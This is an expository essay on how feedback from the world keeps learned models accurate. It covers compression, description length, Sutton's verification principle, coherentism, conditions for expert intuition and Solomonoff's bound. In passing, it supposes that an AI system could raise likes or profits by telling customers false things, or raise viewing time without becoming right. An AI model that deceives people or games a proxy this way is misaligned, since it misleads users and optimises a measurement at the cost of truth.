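# How feedback from the world keeps a learned model true

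## What it means for a learned model to fit, to compress and to be true

A learned model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer sets by working through data. Most learned models are predictive, meaning that they take some of the data and assign probabilities to the rest. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text, and a forecasting model does the same for tomorrow's temperatures. Training finds regularities in the data by changing the parameters in small steps to reduce the model's errors on that data.

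A model can predict its data well and still be wrong about the world, because the data may be wrong or may cover too little of it. Whether anything corrects such a model depends on its feedback, meaning whatever its predictions are tested against after it makes them. Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from statistics and information theory. Suppose a model trains on the written reports of weather stations ("Tuesday, 9 a.m., 14 °C, light rain") and learns to predict the next report. One station has a broken thermometer that reads two degrees too warm, and the observer copies down whatever it shows.

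### Prediction and code length

Training needs a number for how bad a prediction was, which practitioners call the loss. The usual choice is the negative logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that the model gave to what then happened. An outcome given probability 1 costs nothing, an outcome given one half costs 1 bit, and an outcome given one tenth costs 3.32 bits. The average of this loss is the cross-entropy. If p(x) is the actual probability of outcome x and q(x) the model's, then

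H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x).

The unit is the bit because the same number is also a code length, the number of bits needed to write the data down using the model. For every probability distribution q there is a code that gives outcome x a codeword of −log₂ q(x) bits, rounded up, and every code in which no codeword begins another corresponds to a distribution. Grünwald calls this correspondence the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. It holds because short codewords are limited in the same way as high probabilities. Only two codewords have length one and only four have length two, just as at most two outcomes can have probability one half or more and at most four can have a quarter or more. Giving an outcome a short codeword therefore amounts to predicting that it will come up often.

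If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a model with the right probabilities uses 0.15 bits to encode heads and 3.32 to encode tails, an average of 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits per toss. A fair-coin model uses 1 bit for every toss. A thousand tosses therefore take about 469 bits with the right model and 1,000 with the fair-coin model. A model that assigns tails a 90% probability uses about 3,000, three times as many as the fair-coin model.

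No code does better on average than 0.47 bits a toss. That floor is the entropy of the coin, H(p), and the excess above it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q), which for the fair-coin model comes to 0.53 bits:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

Training can reduce only the second term. It reaches zero when the model's probabilities equal those of the source.

A single toss cannot take up 0.15 bits of a message, so the coder must encode the whole sequence together. Arithmetic coding starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part for the symbol that occurred, then divides that part again for the next symbol, until the sequence ends. The message is a binary fraction that identifies the final interval. A sequence to which the model assigns high probability leaves a wide interval, which a few digits can locate. *Language Modeling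 is Monotone Compression* (2026) puts the overhead at no more than 2 bits for the entire output, so the expected length is at most the entropy plus the divergence plus 2 bits.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that ordinary language-model training is therefore already a search for short codes. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, with an arithmetic coder to compress the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. This shrank the text to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip, a standard compression program.

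### The bits that the model itself takes up

The figure of 8.3% leaves out the size of Chinchilla, which is needed to decode the message. At two bytes per parameter, the model is about 140 times as large as the text. When Delétang and colleagues include the parameters, the compressed size is 14,008.3% of the original.

The minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, makes this accounting into a rule for choosing models. In its two-part form it prefers the hypothesis H that minimises

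L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number needed to describe the data D with its help. For the coin, a sender could state the bias by giving the number of heads in 1,000 tosses, at a cost of log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. Grünwald shows that a coarser statement is better, at roughly ½ log₂ n bits for n observations, here about 5 bits plus a small constant. That is a trivial price for a saving of 531 bits. Now take a more elaborate model, in which the chance of heads depends on the previous ten tosses. It has 1,024 parameters, and at 5 bits each they cost more than 5,000 bits, for a sequence that takes 1,000 bits when written out plainly.

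The elaborate model would fit the thousand tosses more closely than the simple one, because its parameters can treat accidental runs as if they were laws. Statisticians call this overfitting. The common remedy is to keep some data out of training and to measure the loss on those held-out data, where a memorised accident is of no use. Description length gives a second defence, provided that the code for hypotheses stays fixed beforehand. After seeing a sequence, anyone can design a code that writes that very sequence as "1", and the resulting short description contains no knowledge at all. (Allowing every computer program as a hypothesis leads to Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal that no machine can compute.)

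Neural networks fit awkwardly into the two-part scheme. Someone must choose a precision for writing down millions of parameters, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that this choice alters the balance between the two terms. They use the prequential code instead. Sender and receiver agree on the network's design, its starting parameters and the training procedure. Both have the inputs (pictures, say), but only the sender has the labels. The sender encodes the first block of labels with the untrained network, both sides train on that block, and the sender uses the resulting network to encode the second block. They repeat this for the remaining blocks. The sender never transmits the parameters, because the receiver can repeat the training. The regret is the total code length minus the length the fully trained network would have needed for the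 same labels, and it serves as the length of the model's description.

In this scheme, the model predicts each label before that label enters the training set, so each label serves once as held-out data. Yang and colleagues found that, on two standard collections of small labelled images, the regret had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones. This is decent evidence that compression, counted properly, goes with generalisation, although the new images come from the same source as the training images.

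### The report and the air temperature

Testing a model on held-out data reveals whether it has memorised its sample. The test doesn't reveal an error present in both the training and held-out data, such as one from the broken thermometer. The weather model can be right in three senses, which people don't distinguish when they casually talk about "accuracy".

A model fits the sample if it has low loss on the reports in the training set. A lookup table of those reports fits the sample perfectly but is useless for predicting tomorrow's report.

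A model fits the data-generating process well when it has low loss on new reports from the same stations. The process is everything that produced the reports, including the weather, the thermometers, the observers' rounding habits and the decision where to put a station. The fit is perfect when the divergence D(p‖q) is zero.

Truth about the weather means that when the model puts the air at the station at 12 °C, the air is at 12 °C. At the station with the broken thermometer, this sense conflicts with the previous one. Suppose the air is at 12 °C and the report will therefore read 14. A model that gives 90% probability to 14 and 10% to 12 incurs a loss of 0.15 bits. A model that reverses these probabilities incurs 3.32 bits, although it is much closer to the truth. Training on the reports will therefore move the model towards the error, and more data from the same station will only reinforce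 it.

Whether the output is true depends on what someone takes it to be about. The value 14 is a correct forecast of the next report but a false statement about the air, and nothing in the loss distinguishes the two interpretations. Data from neighbouring stations would reveal the instrument's offset, and representing it separately from the air temperature would save bits. A capable model might well do this, but its best prediction of the report would still be 14.

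The theory of description length does not guarantee that a model that compresses the data well is true. Grünwald presents it as a method that makes sense whether or not a true distribution exists. He describes the preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples and does not claim that simple models are more likely to be true. In the idealised case where one of the candidate hypotheses really generated the data, the theory guarantees, broadly speaking, that the method will find it given enough data. But that hypothesis is true of the process behind the data, which at the faulty station includes the extra two degrees.

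A language model can also fit its training data well and still produce falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage of training as learning the distribution of text in a large collection that inevitably contains errors and half-truths. The paper also identifies a source of falsehood that would remain if every training sentence were correct. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer the ones it has not seen often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, then by this analysis a model fresh from this stage should be expected to answer at least 20% of birthday questions falsely. A model that matched error-free text exactly would make no such errors, but it would need an impractical amount of data. So false output can come from poor fit to true data as well as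 from good fit to false data. More data of the same kind helps only with the first problem.

### Grounding feedback

Grounding feedback is an error signal that depends on the facts the model is about, not only on the model's output or on opinions of that output. Comparing a forecast with tomorrow's measured temperature is grounding feedback, because the result would change if tomorrow turned out five degrees colder. A comparison with other forecasts issued tonight would give the same result whatever the temperature turned out to be, so it is not grounding feedback. A model may still learn a good deal by imitating a skilled forecaster, but it would also pick up the forecaster's mistakes, and further imitation would never expose them.

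Grounding can be partial. The broken thermometer still rises and falls with the air temperature, so its readings can correct a model that misses a cold front, but never the two-degree error. In practice, most recent learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. ERA5 combines more than ten million observations a day with the output of a physics-based forecasting model, so scoring a learned forecast against it compares the forecast partly with measurements and partly with another model.

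Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, call that practice circular and tested seven learned forecasting systems over India against both ERA5 and 458 ground stations. Average errors in temperature and wind were 15–45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. Some of that gap is not forecast error, since an ERA5 value is an average over a cell roughly 30 km across and a thermometer measures a single point. But the choice of reference can change the result of a comparison. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), an ERA5-trained version of the forecaster GenCast missed about as many heat records as the Centre's physics-based system when the reference was the Centre's operational analysis, and far fewer when the reference was ERA5. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*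 (2026), however, the comparison came out broadly the same with either kind of reference, though the paper acknowledges that both contain errors.

Station readings can also be wrong. In *WeatherReal*, Jin, Weyn and colleagues (2024) built a test set from station measurements and had to remove many readings from faulty sensors. One of their checks takes a year of differences between a station's readings and ERA5, centres a bell curve on the median difference and flags readings that lie far from it. This would catch a sensor that failed for an afternoon, but it would miss a thermometer that read two degrees warm all year, because the constant error would shift the median too.

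Errors in a model's data can be coherent or incoherent, as the two faults show. Coherent errors share a pattern, so they add up and a model can learn them. Incoherent errors differ from case to case and tend to cancel out. If an observer misreads the scale by about two degrees, at random in either direction, the average of 100 readings will typically be off by only 0.2 degrees, whereas the broken thermometer's average is off by the full two. Describing the constant offset takes a few bits once, while the random misreadings add bits to every report. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a false one. At 86 million parameters, the models assigned the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random and 48.8% when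 they followed one consistent false rule. Copying the frequencies in the training data would give 50%.

Three more terms come from building and checking models. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, as the figure in the report stands in for the air temperature. Synthetic data are training data generated by a model rather than recorded from the world, such as weather reports that a language model wrote for stations that never filed them. Repeated training on synthetic data can lead to model collapse, in which models gradually lose accuracy or variety. A verifier is a person, program or model that accepts or rejects outputs before they enter training. A program that discards any generated report more than three degrees from the station's thermometer reading is a verifier with some grounding, even if the thermometer is slightly off. A program that checks against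 a second model's report instead lacks this grounding, because its decision would be the same whatever the weather had been.

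## The argument that knowledge reaches only as far as testing

A thermometer reading can correct a forecast because the reading depends on the weather. Some researchers make the stronger claim that only such feedback can correct a model, so a model is accurate only as far as it has been tested against the facts. The plainest statement of this claim comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. His *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) proposed a "verification principle", which says that a system can create and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself.

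### Sutton's verification principle

Sutton's main example is chess. Early programmers wrote rules for which kind of move to make in which kind of position. But there were too many kinds of position, the rules interfered with one another in unforeseen ways, and the programs needed constant repair. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, instead searched possible continuations and scored each move by the positions it led to. Nobody had to specify that a particular move was good, because the search could establish that.

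However, Deep Blue never tested the formula it used to score the positions where its search stopped. It needed this formula, which people had tuned, because it could not search to the end of a game. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, did assess and improve its own scoring formula, which Sutton counts as a major strength. Both programs took the rules of their game as given. Relying on given rules is harmless in chess, where a programmer can enter the result of every legal move, but riskier for a machine that has to decide whether to take a bagel to a colleague's office without knowing whether she will be there.

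Sutton also criticized handwritten databases of common-sense facts, of which Cyc is the best known. Such a database could store his example, "Birds have wings", and draw conclusions from it, but it would have stored "Birds have wheels" just as well if a programmer had typed that. People had to find and fix the errors, so the database could grow no larger than they could monitor.

Connecting a program to cameras and motors does not solve the problem by itself. In a companion note from the day before, Sutton (2001) described robots that recognised doorways by sight and acted on what they recognised. When such a robot failed to get through a "doorway", it did not use the failure to improve its recognition of doorways. He then considered chairs. A visual chair detector relies on people to say which things are chairs. A robot that has routines for sitting down, and some way of measuring whether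 it has managed to sit, can test the detector's outputs and correct them without help. Strictly, it learns to recognise things it can sit on, which may include a low wall. Sutton admitted that this approach takes a lot of work. Writing "there is a book on the table" takes a moment, but specifying even a few of the sights and touches that would confirm it is a large job.

### Experience, discovery and practice

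In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) apply this argument to language models. Developers typically train these models on human text and then on what the essay calls human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it is prejudging. Someone who bakes the cake, eats it and reports how it tasted supplies a "grounded reward". That report is still a person's judgement, but it depends on how the cake turned out. Silver and Sutton argue that a model that learns from prejudgement cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

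Silver and Sutton's term "grounded signals" is looser than "grounding feedback". They list measurements from a materials simulator among the grounded signals for a stronger material, but a simulator is itself a model, and its figure for tensile strength would stay the same if real samples snapped. They also list likes and profits, which depend on facts about customers, but a system could raise both by telling customers false things.

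In 2026 Sutton applied the principle to discovery, as The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports. He described discovery as variation, which produces different candidates, followed by evaluation, which tests them, and then selective retention of those that pass. A model that only generates text supplies the variation but does not evaluate what it produces, so a good new idea is no more likely to survive than a bad one.

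According to The Decoder, Sutton credits some AI systems with real discovery because they add some form of evaluation. His examples are AlphaGo, the theorem prover AlphaProof, the programming tool Claude Code and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. AlphaFold is an odd example because it learned mostly from protein structures that laboratories had already measured, so other people had done most of the testing behind it before its training began.

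Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues in *Verifiability* (2025) that older software automated what someone could specify, and that learned models automate what someone can verify. A model can practise a task if it can start a new attempt at will, make many attempts efficiently, and have each one scored automatically. Models have improved fast at mathematics and programming, which meet these conditions. They lag behind at tasks that call for strategy or common sense, because there they depend on imitation or on what carries over from other training.

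Karpathy supports this argument with examples but no measurements, and he later qualified it. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) says that a model's abilities also depend on what its developers choose to train it on. He attributes much of GPT-4's improvement at chess to a large amount of chess data in its training set. He also says that a leading model can restructure a program of 100,000 lines and still advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. The effects of testability and developers' choices are hard to separate, because developers have good reason to focus on tasks that are easy to score.

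Karpathy's claim is also about improvement, and only sometimes about truth. One of his verifiable quantities is the time people spend watching videos, which a model can learn to increase without becoming right about anything. In the 2026 talk, Karpathy suggests that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that a council of language models could judge writing. Such a council would produce a score, but the score might not depend on the facts. An O'Reilly article responding to Karpathy argues that verification might be harder than training. Its example is the software developer Tim Bray, who read an AI-generated biography of himself and found many subtle errors that nobody else would have detected.

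### The premises

The thesis that runs through these texts rests on three premises.

1. Learning responds only to the error signal and to the prior, meaning everything the learner brings to the data: its design, its starting parameters and its training procedure.
2. An error signal that would be the same whether or not a claim is true cannot favour the truth.
3. A prior agrees with the facts only by luck or because of earlier testing.

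It follows that accuracy beyond luck needs feedback, at some time, that varies with the facts.

The premise about learning is close to a description of how training works. A typical step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ, Dₜ),

where θ stands for the parameters, D for a batch of data, L for the loss, η for the size of the step and ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A fact about the world can influence the result only through the data, the loss or the choices that people made before training began.

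The premise about the signal follows from Bayes' theorem. For a claim H and a signal E,

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

If the signal is equally probable whether or not the claim is true, the last factor is 1 and the odds do not change.

Information theory extends this to learners that do not reason by Bayes' theorem. The mutual information I(F; M) between a fact F and a model M is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Training computes the model from the data D and the prior, here written θ₀, so the data-processing inequality gives

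I(F; M) ≤ I(F; D, θ₀).

Computation cannot give a model more information about a fact than its inputs contained. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in a sealed room. A model that can call such tosses correctly 90% of the time must have at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about each, where 0.47 is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. If no information about the toss reached the model's data or prior, the model will be right half the time, however large it is.

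The inequality sets only an upper limit. A thermometer with a reversed scale would carry as many bits about the temperature as an accurate one. A signal can therefore vary with the facts and still mislead anyone who takes it at face value.

The premise about priors is the most open to dispute. If a prior matches the facts before training starts, the match either has an explanation or is luck. The dispute is over whether earlier testing is the only possible explanation.

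### Objections

Most of what people know has never been tested case by case. A forecasting rule that works at a few hundred places will often work at thousands of others. Suppose someone checks the rule on 300 cases drawn at random and finds no error. If the rule were wrong in 1% or more of all cases, the probability of finding no error would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Three hundred tests can thus support millions of untested predictions, provided the tested cases are a random sample of the whole. If the tested stations are all in valleys, however, the rule's success on mountain tops depends on whether the learner's prior happens to extend it correctly. Generalisation is therefore consistent with the argument's premises, but it refutes the idea that every claim needs its own test.

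Language models raise a different difficulty, because a model can learn the right boiling point of water from text without testing anything. It can do so because people boiled water, read a thermometer and wrote the number down. If water had boiled at 90 °C, they would have written 90 °C instead, so text varies with the facts through the people who write it. The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* makes a similar objection to Silver and Sutton, arguing that an account built around reward leaves out learning from others through language, one of the main ways people learn.

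Silver and Sutton stress the danger of depending on other people's tests. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained it by God. People got past each stage by experiment, and Silver and Sutton write that without such contact with the world, a system becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They are right that a model would inherit the errors in its texts, but it would also inherit tested knowledge. Texts from 1,000 years ago recorded when to sow and how to work iron, which people had tested over many generations. The sowing dates and the theology both appear consistently in the texts, so consistency alone would not separate the tested claims from the untested ones.

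Mathematics seems to need no feedback from the world. The number 97 is necessarily prime, so it makes little sense to ask what signal would have arrived if it were not. For such cases the premise needs rewording, most naturally to ask whether the signal differs between true and false claims across many claims of the same kind. Trial division meets that standard, because it finds a factor of 91 (7 × 13) and none of 97, and a computer can do it without observing the outside world. AlphaProof, according to Silver and Sutton, started from around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. The thesis therefore cannot require observation of the outside world for every kind of knowledge, but it can still require a test. Putting mathematics to use does require measurement, since a proof that a bridge will stand is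 only as reliable as the measured strength of the steel.

Some priors may still have an advantage that owes nothing to testing. Simplicity is the usual candidate, but a preference for simple descriptions helps only if the world is simple in the relevant way, and that too is either luck or something people have learned. Other good priors turn out to have been learned themselves. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton describes prior knowledge as whatever a mind has already learned and starts from when learning more. His co-founder Javed makes the same point about driving simulators. Engineers build one, train a car in it, find that the real road differs, and repair the simulator, so feedback from the road reaches the car through the engineers.

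### A strong version and a weak one

Anyone who gives these replies gives up Sutton's strong version of the thesis, in which the system must itself test what it knows, and keeps a weaker one. The weaker version requires only some causal route from the facts to the model, which may pass through other people, earlier generations or a sample of cases.

The strong version is false as a condition on accuracy. The boiling point of water is a counterexample, and so is any prediction that a well-tested rule makes about a new case. The 2001 essay also forecast that nobody would ever build really large knowledge systems as long as people had to find and correct the errors. Language models count against that forecast, because they hold more than any person could review. Sutton's prediction that such systems would be brittle and unreliable has held up better.

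The strong version works better as an account of how knowledge stays correct. Sutton mentions a database entry recording a meeting at 3:30. The entry was true because somebody looked at a diary. Once the meeting moves, that earlier look is no longer any use, and only a new check can correct the entry. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he and Javed generalise this into what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, so every model is a rough approximation that fits the part of the world the agent has experienced and needs new corrections when the agent encounters another part. Javed adds that a system can use experience to fix a simulator it learned itself, whereas a simulator that people built changes only when people notice the fault.

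The weak version of the argument is only that a model cannot be accurate if there is no route from the facts to the model, as in the sealed room. That claim is so limited that it is hard to deny, but this also means it settles little. In most real cases the route exists but is long, narrow or distorted, and the weak version can't be used to work out how accurate a model will be then.

### Older forms of the argument

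Philosophers have long debated a similar thesis, mostly about people's beliefs. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified when it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs that support one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the isolation objection to this view. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a system of beliefs could be coherent without any contact with the world. A related objection is that for any coherent system, there could be an equally coherent one that contradicts it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives an example against the related theory that truth itself consists in coherence. "I am a coffee cup" fits perfectly well with "I am not a human", "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces".

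In defence of coherence, the philosopher C. I. Lewis compared it in 1946 to agreement among witnesses, none of whom would be convincing alone. But coherence adds support only when the separate reports already have some connection to the facts. Suppose the probability of frost on a given night is 10%, and each witness reports frost with probability 80% if there was frost and 20% if there was none. One report raises the probability of frost to 31%, two independent reports to 64%, and three to 88%. If two of the three witnesses merely copied the third, their agreement leaves it at 31%. If each witness instead reports frost half the time whatever the weather, the probability stays at 10% however many of them agree.

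Laurence BonJour, the best-known coherentist of the 1980s, tried to build a connection to the world into his theory. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), he required a justified system to give weight to "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which occur to a person without inference, as when someone glances at a desk and believes there is a red book on it. Critics replied that if the system only has to contain the belief that it receives such input, a fantasy could meet the requirement too. They added that if the system must actually receive the input, its justification depends partly on something besides coherence. BonJour later abandoned coherentism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many such theories are better classed as weak foundationalism, the view that coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have a little credibility of their own, such as observations.

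The psychologist Donald Campbell reached the thesis from evolution. In his 1960 paper *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*, he argued that every real gain in knowledge comes from a process that produces variations, selects among them consistently and preserves the ones selected. Sutton's three-part account of discovery is nearly the same. By "blind" Campbell meant that a new variation, which need not be random, goes beyond what the organism already knows, so its success is not assured.

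Campbell also explained why intelligent creatures seem to do so little trial and error. They use vicarious selectors, which are internal or remote tests that stand in for the direct one. An animal that can see, for example, can reject a blocked path from a distance instead of bumping into the obstacle. Memory and thought allow trials without movement, and imitation and language let one animal learn from another's trials. Each substitute is itself a product of earlier selection by more direct and riskier tests. This is the best support for the premise about priors, because it explains good innate guesses without appealing to luck. But a substitute can fail. Sweetness is a vicarious selector for nutritious food, yet saccharin tastes sweet and provides no nutrition.

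The same idea can answer the question of what makes a state inside an organism or machine represent one thing and not another. Teleosemantics, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, explains this by the history of selection. On one common reading, a frog's visual signal is about food because acting on such signals fed the frog's ancestors, and the signal is mistaken when a pellet of lead shot sets it off. In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of AI agents, adopted a general form of this account, in which a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately.

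By Demski's criterion, the weather model's output of 14 is about the faulty station's report and not about the air, because training optimised the output to match the report. But if feedback determines what a representation is about, the thesis that representations are accurate mainly about the things they had feedback on becomes less surprising and less informative.

### When feedback makes human experts reliable

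Psychologists have evidence on the thesis from people who make predictions for a living under very different conditions. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), Robin Hogarth distinguishes kind learning environments from wicked ones. In a kind environment, feedback is prompt and accurate, and it comes from the same conditions in which the person will later make judgments. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing, late or misleading.

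Hogarth describes an early twentieth-century physician who had a reputation for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues, made his prediction and was usually right. He was giving them the disease himself, because he did not wash his hands between patients. His feedback was quick and clear, but it was useless as a test of his skill, because the patients would have fallen ill whether or not he could detect typhoid by touch.

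Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote the standard treatment, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), after years of disagreement. Kahneman had documented errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often excellent. They agree on two requirements for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain stable relations between the available cues and later events, and the expert must have had a real chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both requirements, and some could identify infants with a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Stock-pickers and long-range political forecasters do not meet both. Kahneman and Klein also found that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since people can feel just as sure where they have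 learned nothing.

Kahneman later compared two medical specialties in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Anaesthetists see the effect of what they do almost at once, whereas radiologists hear little about whether their diagnoses were right.

This evidence agrees with the thesis but supports it less strongly than it may seem to, because the occupations differ in more than their feedback. A stock-picker gets a price every second, and probably fails because the available cues hardly predict prices, a problem that no amount of testing could fix. The evidence does show fairly clearly that experience and intelligence are not enough without feedback, and that an expert can be reliable on one question and unreliable on a closely related one.

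### Meaning and accuracy

The word "grounding" also belongs to an older debate about a different question, how symbols come to mean anything to the system that uses them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up definitions forever without learning what a single word refers to. In his 2025 exchange with a chatbot, *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, Harnad argues that a system must first learn some categories by sensing and handling their members. It can then learn others from verbal definitions, just as a dictionary reader who already understands a small set of words can work out the rest. In his view, language models are like dictionaries, useful tools for a reader who already has the grounding.

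Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine an octopus that taps the undersea cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to answer in one islander's place. It does well at small talk. Then the other islander reports a bear attack and asks what to do with some sticks, and the octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

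Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière disagree in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They distinguish several things that writers have called grounding and argue that the central one is reference, the relation by which a word or an internal state picks out something in the world. In their view, a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, which depends on a suitable causal history and a process that selected the system's states for tracking the world. They argue that some language models may have both, for instance through training on human judgements of whether their answers are true. This argument again relies on teleosemantics, which explains why the two debates are so often treated as one.

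Whether a system's internal states refer to the world and whether they are accurate are still separate questions, because either property can occur without the other. Sutton's robot had a doorway detector connected to a camera and wheels, so its internal state referred to things in the world if any machine's does, but it kept mistaking other things for doorways because nothing corrected it. A model trained only on text may give the right boiling point for water at any altitude, and a philosopher who denies that it means anything by "water" can still confirm the answer by measuring the boiling point on a mountain.

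## Whether compression by itself favours true statements

Text contains many statements about the same facts, and the true ones must agree with each other. A model that learns only from text cannot test these statements, but if it searches for the shortest description of all its training data, it might still pick out the true ones, because their agreement makes them shorter to describe together.

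Suppose two towns are 120 km apart. Road atlases, bus timetables, fuel receipts and cyclists' diaries all contain details of journeys between them, and the distance accounts for most of those details. One writer misremembers it as 95 km and another as 140. A compressor can store the true distance once and use it thousands of times, but it has to store each mistake separately. Even if only 30% of writers give the correct distance and the other 70% are wrong in seventy different ways, the correct figure is still by far the most useful one to store.

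Real models also lack the room to store everything. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* describes language-model training as keeping only the information relevant to the training objective. A model trained this way is more likely to lose an error that occurs once in a billion sentences than a fact that helps to predict thousands of sentences.

### A thousand wrong sums

Scattered errors add to the length of a compressed text. Suppose a text answers 1,000 sums twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, with the lines shuffled, and the receiver already knows how to add. Because half the answers are right, the code uses 1 bit per line to mark whether the answer is right. A right answer needs nothing more, so the 1,000 right lines take 1,000 bits.

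Suppose the writer picked each wrong answer at random from 100 wrong numbers. The code must also specify which number was picked, which takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 more bits per line, so the wrong lines take 1,000 × 7.64 ≈ 7,640 bits. If the wrong answer is instead always one too high, the code can include the rule "add one" once, using perhaps 20 bits. The wrong lines then take about 1,020 bits, almost the same as the right ones.

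The random errors take about seven and a half times as many bits to encode as the consistent ones. In this example, compression favours the truth only because the errors are disordered, and this advantage vanishes when they follow a short rule.

But false answers can each take many bits to encode and still have a high total probability. Because code lengths correspond to probabilities, both codes assign the correct answer a probability of one half. In the text with random errors, each of the 100 wrong answers gets 1/200, and together they get the other half. No other code does better on average. A model that raised the correct answer to 60% and cut the wrong ones to 40% would need about 59 more bits for the 2,000 lines. Ideal compression therefore reproduces the frequencies in the text, and a model that gives true answers a higher probability than their frequency compresses slightly worse.

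The argument does hold for someone who takes only the model's most likely answer. With random errors, the correct answer is 100 times as probable as any single wrong one, so this person always gets the right sum, even though half the sums in the text are wrong. With the "add one" rule, the right and wrong answers are equally probable, and a slight majority of wrong lines would make the wrong answer the most likely.

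### What Solomonoff's bound promises

The best-known theorem in favour of compression concerns Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It considers every program that a universal computer could run and weights each one by its length. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, defines the weight of a sequence x as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and l(p) is the length of p in bits. A 10-bit program contributes about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. M(x) is the probability that the computer would print something beginning with x if coin flips supplied its program. To predict the next bit, the method compares the weight of x followed by 1 with the weight of x followed by 0. It keeps every explanation that fits the data so far, and the short ones count for most.

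Solomonoff proved a limit on how wrong these predictions can be in total:

Σₜ E[(M(1 | past) − μ(1 | past))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ).

Here μ is the process that actually produces the data, which must be one whose probabilities a computer could calculate. At each step t, μ(1 | past) is the real probability that the next bit is 1, given everything before it, and M(1 | past) is the predicted probability. E takes the average over the sequences that μ might produce. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ, and ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35. (Strictly, the bound has an additional constant that depends on the choice of computer.)

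The proof relies on μ being one of the weighted explanations, with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). M therefore gives any sequence at least that fraction of the probability that μ gives it. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* sets out this step for mixtures in general. Encoding a sequence with M instead of μ takes at most K(μ) extra bits, however long the sequence is. The expected number of extra bits is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences at every step, so that sum is at most K(μ) ln 2 in natural logarithms. For a prediction with two outcomes, the divergence in these units is at least twice the squared difference between the probabilities, so dividing by two gives the bound. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the bound without the factor of one half because it adds up the squared errors for both possible next bits.

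If the shortest program for μ takes 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347 over an infinite number of predictions. A prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so on average there can be no more than about 35,000 such predictions. The rest are nearly as good as those of someone who knew the process from the start.

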